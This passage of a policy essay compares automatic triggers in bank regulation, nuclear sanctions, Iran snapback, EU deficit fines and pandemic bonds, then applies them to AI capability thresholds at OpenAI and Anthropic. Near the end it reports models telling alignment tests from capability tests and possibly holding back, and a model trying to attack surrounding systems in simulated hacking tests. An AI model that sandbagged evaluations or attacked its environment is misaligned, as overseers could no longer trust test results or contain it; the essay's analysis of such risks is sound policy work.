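| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Regulator must take at least one listed action, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss managers |
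| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | Closure or a documented alternative within 90 days |

A bank counts as well capitalized only if it passes every test, and failing any one makes it undercapitalized. The lowest category is based on tangible equity, a strict measure of capital that excludes assets such as goodwill, which can't be sold to repay depositors.

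By the 90-day deadline, the regulator must either appoint a receiver to take over the bank or choose another course and explain in writing why it would work better. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, has to agree. The alternative lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new finding. If the bank's equity still averages below the line in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell below, the regulator must appoint a receiver, unless the bank meets several conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. A regulator can therefore delay a closure for about a year, but only by repeatedly giving reasons that a second agency accepts.

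The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the system, so the trigger caught 92% of the failures. Only 76 of the 569 had recovered fully or closed at little or no cost to the fund by the end of the period, which suggests that most of the banks the trigger caught were in serious trouble.

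But Congress wanted to protect the insurance fund, and all 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that never triggered the system. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that banks that had gone through the process had losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If a bank's accounts are accurate, closing it at 2% should cost the fund almost nothing, because its assets still exceed its debts. For the fund to lose 27.7% of assets on a bank closed at exactly 2%, the assets would have to bring in about 30% less than the accounts showed. Part of the gap was probably the cost of selling loans in a terrible market, but part was losses the banks had not yet recorded.

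GAO called capital a late signal because trouble with loans, earnings or management usually appears before capital falls. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. GAO built a model that used capital along with bad loans, earnings, easily sold assets and the concentration of lending. For early 2008, the model estimated an average 3% chance of failure within a year for healthy banks and about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the system.

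Regulators had also seen the warnings. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. The law let regulators treat a bank as if it were in a lower capital category because of bad management or risky loans, though never as critically undercapitalized. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the bank failed. This is good evidence for automatic triggers in principle, since officials with both the warning and the power to act still hesitated, but Congress had tied the automatic requirements to the wrong measure.

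GAO recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger based on an earlier signal. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) also reported that regulators had applied the rules appropriately and that relying on capital had inherent limits. This weakness remained in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day from Silicon Valley Bank, which was still well capitalized on paper.

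The system did have benefits. FDIC staff told GAO that the 90-day deadline gave buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. The deadline also helped state regulators who were under heavy pressure to delay closing banks. Banks also hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds. This last effect may be the most valuable, but GAO's comparison of losses could not measure it because the comparison included only banks that failed.

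Some officials and an industry group told GAO that a large bank short of capital was more likely than a small one to get financial help or extra time. During the crisis, the government assisted Citigroup under an exception for risks to the whole financial system.

### Nuclear sanctions and the wheat auction

The Pressler Amendment of 1985 required most American economic and military aid to Pakistan to end automatically unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one.

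Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certification every year through 1989, despite growing evidence that Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan was then the main route for American weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Officials could defend the certifications by reading "possess" narrowly, so that a country with a set of unassembled parts did not possess a device. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000), Bush could not certify, and the prohibitions took effect.

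Pakistan's program had also advanced by then, so the timing does not prove that the decision was political. But the law left the president to judge whether the condition for the ban had been met, and for five years those judgments suited American policy. In 1995 Congress exempted most economic aid from the ban.

The Glenn Amendment of 1994 can be triggered by a nuclear test, which is much harder to dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* explains that the law requires economic and military sanctions on countries that engage in certain kinds of proliferation, including a nuclear test by a country that the law does not recognize as a nuclear power. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998.

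| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 13 May 1998 | India carries out five tests |
| 13 May 1998 | President Clinton announces sanctions on India |
| 28 and 30 May 1998 | Pakistan tests, and sanctions follow |
| 14 July 1998 | A new law exempts financing for food exports for a year |
| October 1998 | Congress lets the president waive many of the sanctions for a year |
| 7 November 1998 | Clinton eases the sanctions |
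| October 1999 | Congress lets the president waive all of them indefinitely |

The United States imposed the first sanctions within two days of the first nuclear test, with no argument about whether a test had taken place. Members of Congress had immediately demanded them. The first exemption came 62 days later (Medalia and Rennack, 1998, *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*). President Clinton signed it the day before a Pakistani wheat auction in which American farmers wanted to bid. The sanctions had cut off credit that helped pay for the farmers' exports, so the automatic penalty also hurt voters in farm states such as Kansas.

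The original law gave the president no simple way to lift the sanctions, so India and Pakistan had little reason to offer anything in exchange for relief. After Congress gave the president power to waive sanctions, the White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) presented the November changes as a response to "positive steps" by both countries. The 1999 law extended this waiver power to military sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

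The sanctions also failed to deter Pakistan, which tested 15 days after the United States imposed them on India. But Pakistan faced enormous pressure to match its rival, and the Pressler Amendment had already cut off much of the American aid it could have lost, so its decision to test is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it seems.

### Reversing the veto on Iran

In July 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231, which United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces, set out a way to bring the sanctions back if Iran broke its commitments. Diplomats call it snapback, and it works as follows:

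1. A country that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. A 30-day period begins.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. If the Council has not adopted that resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return.

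A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions on a country. Here the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Any one of the United States, Britain and France could therefore restore them, even if the other 14 members objected.

The United States tried first, notifying the Council on 20 August 2020 that Iran was in breach, although it had itself left the deal in May 2018. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that nothing in the text had removed it. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the president declined to take the process further. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government treated them as in force, and the next administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

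Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits by then, so there was little dispute about the facts. The argument was now over whether a country that had withdrawn from the deal could still use the mechanism.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and on 28 August 2025 they started the 30-day process, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). On 19 September a Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four members in favor, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to extend the relief failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

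The resolution to continue sanctions relief failed without a veto because it received only four of the nine votes it needed. But the reversed procedure, which required a vote to keep the relief rather than to impose sanctions, still decided the result. The nine members who opposed continuing the relief would have been just enough to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

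Russia and China again disputed who was entitled to start the process. Russia's representative called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the deal who had no grounds for invoking it, and China's blamed the American withdrawal for Iran's breaches. Britain's representative told the Council that the resolution required only a participant's notification. Most of the Council rejected the Russian and Chinese arguments, which were weaker than those made against Washington in 2020 because the Europeans had never left the deal.

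Snapback shortened only the last part of the delay. By France's account, Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, so the Europeans waited about six years before triggering it, partly because they were using the threat as leverage. Britain was still offering in September 2025 to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and negotiated seriously. The Europeans finally had to decide because the resolution was about to expire. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), its provisions would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. A notice sent after 18 September would have been too late to take effect.

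Once the automatic part of snapback was over, decisions were again subject to veto. Snapback restored a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but Security Council members had to appoint the experts by consensus and never did, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. On 17 September 2026, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal.

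The two sides now disagree about whether the sanctions exist. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) describes them as still in effect, with freezes on Iranian assets and a halt to arms deals. Russia maintains that snapback was illegal. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), it also told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer on the agenda. China has backed the argument that all UN measures on Iran ended under the deal. In 2025 Iran called the attempt to restore them baseless, and in 2026 it thanked Russia and China for their vetoes.

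A week before those vetoes, Russia and China had also opposed reactivating the Council's sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The drafters could have avoided part of this trouble by letting the secretary-general appoint the experts unless the Council voted to stop him. France has said it will look at other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024.

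### Europe's deficit fines

The European Union used the same reversal in its rules on budget deficits. Its members promise to keep their annual deficits below 3% of GDP. The European Commission monitors deficits and recommends each step toward a penalty, but under the original rules the governments' finance ministers had to approve each step by a large majority.

In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving France and Germany, which had both exceeded the limit, a step closer to fines. Too few ministers supported the recommendation, and the ministers instead adopted their own text, which put the procedure on hold. In July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled that text because the rules gave the ministers no power to write it. But the court ruled that their failure to approve the Commission's recommendation was not a decision it could annul. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

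The EU tried again after the debt crisis of 2010. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority now requires 55% of the countries voting, representing 65% of their population. Under the old procedure, ministers representing 40% of the population could block a fine, because the remaining 60% would fall short of the 65% needed to approve it. With reversed voting they can't, because the 65% is now needed to reject it.

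The first real use came in July 2016, when the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. This obliged the Commission to recommend a fine. The standard amount was 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain, but the 2011 regulation let the Commission reduce or cancel the fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or a reasoned request from the government. Both governments sent requests, and the Commission recommended fines of zero. Because of the reversed vote, the ministers would have needed a qualified majority to raise them.

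The Commission had a fair case for leniency, because both countries had been through deep recessions and a fine would have made their deficits larger. It was also making political choices. That May its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had explained its leniency on France's budget by saying "because it is France".

The year before, the EU had fined Spain about €19 million because officials in the Valencia region had misreported spending, which distorted the national deficit figures. That fine may have gone through partly because it was about a hundredth the size of the later one and punished dishonest reporting, which nobody wanted to defend.

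False figures are a serious problem for any trigger that relies on numbers from the regulated party. In October 2009 Greece's new government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%. Faster voting would not have helped before then, because ministers were relying on the lower figure.

### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank tried to keep official hesitation from delaying money for epidemic control. It sold investors $320 million of bonds and $105 million of related insurance contracts. Investors earned high interest, but if an epidemic met conditions written into the contracts, some or all of their money would go to poor countries fighting the disease. An outside company would do the calculation, so payment would not depend on a decision by donors.

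The conditions included minimum numbers of cases and deaths, with at least 20 deaths in a second country. For a coronavirus, 12 weeks also had to pass after the outbreak began, and cases had to be growing fast enough in the poorer countries the bonds protected.

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful died in neighboring Uganda, so the bonds' automatic trigger was not met and they paid nothing. A separate cash fund in the same program, which officials could release at their discretion, provided about $60 million.

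COVID-19 passed the 12-week mark in late March 2020. In the first calculation, recorded cases in the poorer countries were not growing fast enough to trigger a payout, partly because those countries could test few people. On 17 April, 11 weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, the company found that the outbreak had met every condition. The WHO had counted about 140,000 deaths by that date. The payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

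The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out only after every condition in the contract was met, so the slowest condition set the date of the payout. The Bank used several conditions because investors demand more interest on a bond that is more likely to lose them money, and each extra condition reduced that risk. A looser trigger would have paid out sooner, but the donors who covered much of the interest would have had to pay more in every year without an epidemic. The Bank did not issue a second set of these bonds.

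### What an AI law could copy

Putting the automatic step next to the choices around it shows where each system lost time.

| Trigger | Time from condition to consequence | Where people still had a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | 90 days, or up to about a year | How banks valued loans, and whether regulators chose an alternative to closure |
| Pressler Amendment | Immediate once a certification lapsed | The president's yearly judgment |
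| Glenn Amendment | 2 days for India | Congress could change the law |
| Snapback, 2025 | 30 days from notice, about six years from the first breaches | When to give notice, and whether to appoint monitors |
| EU deficit fines | Never imposed on Spain or Portugal | The Commission's power to recommend zero |
| Pandemic bonds | About 15 weeks from the start of COVID-19 | The conditions agreed with investors |

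The experience with banks is a strong warning against AI triggers that depend on harm having already happened. A bank's capital at least tends to fall before depositors lose money, whereas three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident apply only after someone is hurt. The warning applies less to compute thresholds, which take effect before training starts but go out of date.

The additional, earlier trigger that GAO suggested would probably suit AI well, as long as it led to a milder response. Regulators might reasonably stop a bank from paying dividends if it had a 20% chance of failing, but they would rarely want to close it, because it would probably survive. Similarly, a worrying test result could automatically start an outside inspection of an AI model.

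Pressure to amend the law would be at least as strong for AI as it was for the Glenn Amendment, where Congress took 62 days to make an exception for farmers. If an automatic trigger shut down a model that hospitals and banks relied on, they would immediately press legislators for relief. Drafters could reduce the pressure by writing narrow exemptions in advance, along with the conditions for lifting the restriction. The company could then end the shutdown by meeting those conditions instead of persuading Congress to repeal the law. A treaty is harder to amend than a statute, but a government that dislikes the result can withdraw from it.

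An AI treaty with a snapback clause would face almost the same dispute over standing. It should name the governments that can start the process and specify whether a government keeps that right after it withdraws or breaks the rules itself. The same question would arise over inspections that one party can demand. Standing matters much less within a single country, because a statute can name one agency and courts can settle whether that agency acted within its powers.

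At least one AI law, SB 53, already has the flaw that delayed the pandemic bonds' payout. Its only incident category without an injury requirement joins three disputed elements with "and", so a report isn't due until all three are clear. Adding conditions reduced the interest the World Bank paid on the bonds, but a state saves very little by making a short report harder to trigger.

Automatic triggers achieved some things that discretion had not. Snapback restored sanctions in law over the objections of two permanent members, and the United States imposed sanctions on India under the Glenn Amendment in two days. Legislators writing AI laws could reasonably hope for an equally fast first response if the trigger condition is as unambiguous as a nuclear explosion. Training a model above a fixed compute limit might meet that standard, but "able to help design a biological weapon" would not, because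 two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree.

Capital ratios gave a badly misleading picture of the banks that failed in the crisis, even though accounting rules, quarterly reports and professional examiners supported them. The FDIC could find out how misleading the ratios were by selling the banks' assets, but a developer that releases a model after a reassuring test may never learn what the test missed.

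Thresholds also change behavior differently in banking and AI. A bank that wants to stay above the 2% line can raise more capital, which makes it safer. An AI developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold could make its model less dangerous, but it could also get a lower score for the same model by testing it less thoroughly.

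## Whether a dangerous capability can be measured well enough to serve as a trigger

Bank regulators at least agreed on how to calculate capital, whereas AI developers write their own capability thresholds, choose and run the tests, and announce the results. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company can now break the law by ignoring its own threshold.

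### How a company's threshold works

A company starts with a threat scenario, such as a criminal using its model to shut down a power grid. It works out what ability the model would need for this to happen, sets the threshold at that ability, and chooses tests for it. Some companies also set a warning level below the threshold, since a model can improve between rounds of tests. Crossing the threshold leads to safeguards or a delay, as in Karnofsky's if-then commitments.

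The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards. OpenAI still applied these thresholds in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

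Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets lower "alert thresholds" as warnings. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, judged in October 2026 that Google DeepMind was well short of its alert thresholds for AI that does AI research. The published test summary for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both Critical Capability Levels in this area as "not reached".

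Anthropic's rules have changed the most. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version took effect in July. The policy now relies more on published risk reports and safety goals. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that it separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures for the whole industry, which the company won't commit to taking alone.

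### Waiting for proof or acting on doubt

A company can act once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or as soon as tests can no longer rule it out. Suppose the company considers an ability proven at a probability of 90% and ruled out below 5%. If a model had a 30% chance of having the ability, the company would act under the second rule but not the first. By the earlier formula for false alarms, a $100 million shutdown was worthwhile above 9% when $1 billion was at stake, so waiting for proof is usually too slow when the possible loss is large.

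The two approaches also give companies different reasons to test. A company that has to act only once a dangerous capability is proven can avoid acting by never building a good test. If it must instead keep safeguards until it rules the capability out, it needs a good test before it can remove them.

A trigger that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out a capability may eventually apply to every new model. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than an earlier one, Opus 4.5. This was a sensible compromise, because a report takes little effort and it is much easier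 to tell whether a model outperforms its predecessor than whether it could replace a researcher.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

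OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined strong hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Clearer wording would have settled only part of the dispute. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment to conclude that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. The Midas Project answered that nobody could be sure of this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks alone. OpenAI's evidence might be enough if the framework applies only to proven autonomy, but it is weak if the company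 has to rule autonomy out.

California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own framework and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the framework or lie about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release.

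Courts generally read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a good reason to write them clearly.

### The Astra pause

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

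On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

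On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have developed Astra under the old rules for another 25 days.

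This is the best example so far of a capability trigger working. The company had defined the danger in advance, recognized it before anyone was harmed, and restricted its work within a day, though nobody can know whether the restrictions prevented anything.

The threshold explains only part of what OpenAI paused that summer. An incident, the Hugging Face breach, had already led the company to stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the breach and Astra as reasons the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

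OpenAI probably found the trigger easier to obey because the framework called for stronger safeguards and didn't require it to abandon the model. Even so, monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra's workloads were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. But OpenAI kept the model and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough for release. It was also under unusual scrutiny after the breach, so the episode is weaker evidence of what a company would do without such scrutiny.

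### Anthropic's forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it when its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, rather than extra staff or computing power. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" such a doubling, so a forecast is enough.

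| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its filing to sell shares warns that it may notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing admits that this has already happened and says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled |
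| 9 November | Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

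A threshold of 2 falls near the middle of this confidence interval. If we treat the interval as a rough guide to probability, there was around a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. The estimate also depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who could test only the public models would have thought the company was further from its threshold.

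METR also reviewed the August risk report and found that its public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by early November (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

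The policy's wording probably changed the date more than the measurements did. The February version could have meant a doubling in either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic ruled out the second meaning. Researchers can become much more productive without doubling the pace of progress, because they also need computing power for experiments. In July, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good as before, every standard economic model METR tried implied that researchers' output had more than doubled. For example, if half of a researcher's work is coding, one simple model multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Under the meaning it rejected, Anthropic would have met the threshold months before November.

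Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations. Test scores lag behind the research that produces them, so by the time the scores show a doubling, the company has already done much of the work the threshold is supposed to govern.

But outsiders can't do much to check a forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. A company free to withhold such details could put off a trigger for years by forecasting slow progress. Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors, who can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so another developer might be less forthcoming in an ordinary safety report.

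Meeting the "dramatic acceleration" threshold led to a smaller response than its name suggests. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems, and do more security research and alignment tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should, so the pause looks like a separate decision rather than an automatic result of meeting the threshold.

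### Why test scores mislead

If a model gets a perfect score, the test was too easy to measure its full ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. But with only 20 tasks, a model that solves half could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.

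ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had also reached their ceiling. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these abilities were becoming harder to measure as well. Tests therefore become less useful just as models approach the dangerous range, unless somebody keeps writing harder ones.

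Scores also depend on the tools a model has and how hard the tester tries. OpenAI's results on the newer test came from a version of Astra with special access for security work, and ordinary users would get less from the default version. The number of attempts matters even more. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker can keep trying, so a company that reports only the 10% figure badly understates the danger. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

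Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In a study that METR published on 16 November 2026, AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well in alignment tests and hold back in capability tests. The study is good evidence that models can tell the tests apart, but not that they use this ability to hide their capabilities.

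It also weakens one of the more reassuring results about Astra. OpenAI gave its models nearly impossible hacking tasks in a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognized that it was being tested.

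The companies also evaluate themselves, and they can do it badly without meaning to. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safeguards.

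### What a cut-off can and cannot do

To see how much these errors matter, suppose a test scores 1,000 models from 0 to 100, and 100 of the models are dangerous. Harmless models average 50 and dangerous ones average 70, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 | Share of alarms that are real |
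|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 450 | 18% |
| 55 | 7 | 278 | 25% |
| 60 | 16 | 143 | 37% |
| 65 | 31 | 60 | 53% |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 71% |

Raising the cut-off reduces mistaken shutdowns but misses more dangerous models, and lowering it does the reverse. If a missed danger costs $1 billion and a mistaken shutdown costs $100 million, the total loss is smallest at a cut-off of about 60. The loss there is roughly $30 billion, compared with $47 billion at 50 and $52 billion at 70. If an alarm leads only to a $1 million inspection, the best cut-off drops to about 36, and the company would inspect around nine in ten models.

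A test this rough is therefore good enough to trigger an inspection or tighter security, but a poor basis for an automatic shutdown. Even at the best cut-off, nearly two in three shutdowns would stop a harmless model, and 16 of the 100 dangerous models would still pass.

Suppose the company tests carelessly, and every model scores 10 points too low. At a cut-off of 60, the number of dangerous models that pass rises from 16 to 50. False alarms fall from 143 to 20, so anyone who counted only the alarms would think the models had become safer.

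### Margins, more tests and outside testers

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 exactly cancels a 10-point shortfall and brings the number of missed models back to 16. But if the company had in fact tested properly, the lower cut-off would produce 450 false alarms instead of 143. Choosing the margin therefore requires a rough estimate of the shortfall, which often nobody has. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin for further scaling of its models. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence.

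Using several tests can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a company runs three independent tests, each as accurate as the one in the example, and raises an alarm when a model scores above 60 on at least two. It would miss about 7 dangerous models instead of 16 and raise about 61 false alarms instead of 143. This works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If the staff prompt the model badly in all three, or the model recognizes all three as tests, the extra tests will reduce errors very little.

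Different kinds of evidence are less likely than similar tests to share a flaw, but they are harder to combine. METR had test scores, interviews and data on computing power, but its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

Outside testers have less reason to go easy on a company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. But METR depends on those companies for access. While METR was still at work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

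The terms for outside review have varied a lot. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a separate review in October, though it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This gives managers less control over who examines their work, but the company still decides what the public can read.

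Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California will need a stronger system of evaluators to check companies' claims under SB 53. A legal right of access would help, because evaluators would no longer need to stay on good terms with the companies they criticize. Such access would not mean publishing everything, and Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is reasonable, since faster competitors would make the danger worse. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could let officials examine the forecast without giving it to other developers.

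## Who decides that a trigger has been met, and what applies while they disagree

Congress could use a subpoena to learn how Anthropic made its forecast, but somebody would still have to decide whether the forecast met the threshold. So far the developer has usually decided, as OpenAI did with Astra. Four other parties could decide instead, and each has a different weakness.

| Who decides | What they can see | How fast they can decide | What they stand to lose or gain |
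|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own logs, models and staff | Hours | Pays for any restriction |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Days to months | Blame for a missed danger or a needless shutdown |
| An expert panel | Mostly what a regulator passes on | Weeks | Little directly, though members may want to work for developers later |
| A court | What the two sides put before it | Days for an interim order, years for a judgment | Very little |
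| One party to a treaty | Its own intelligence | Hours | May want to slow a rival |

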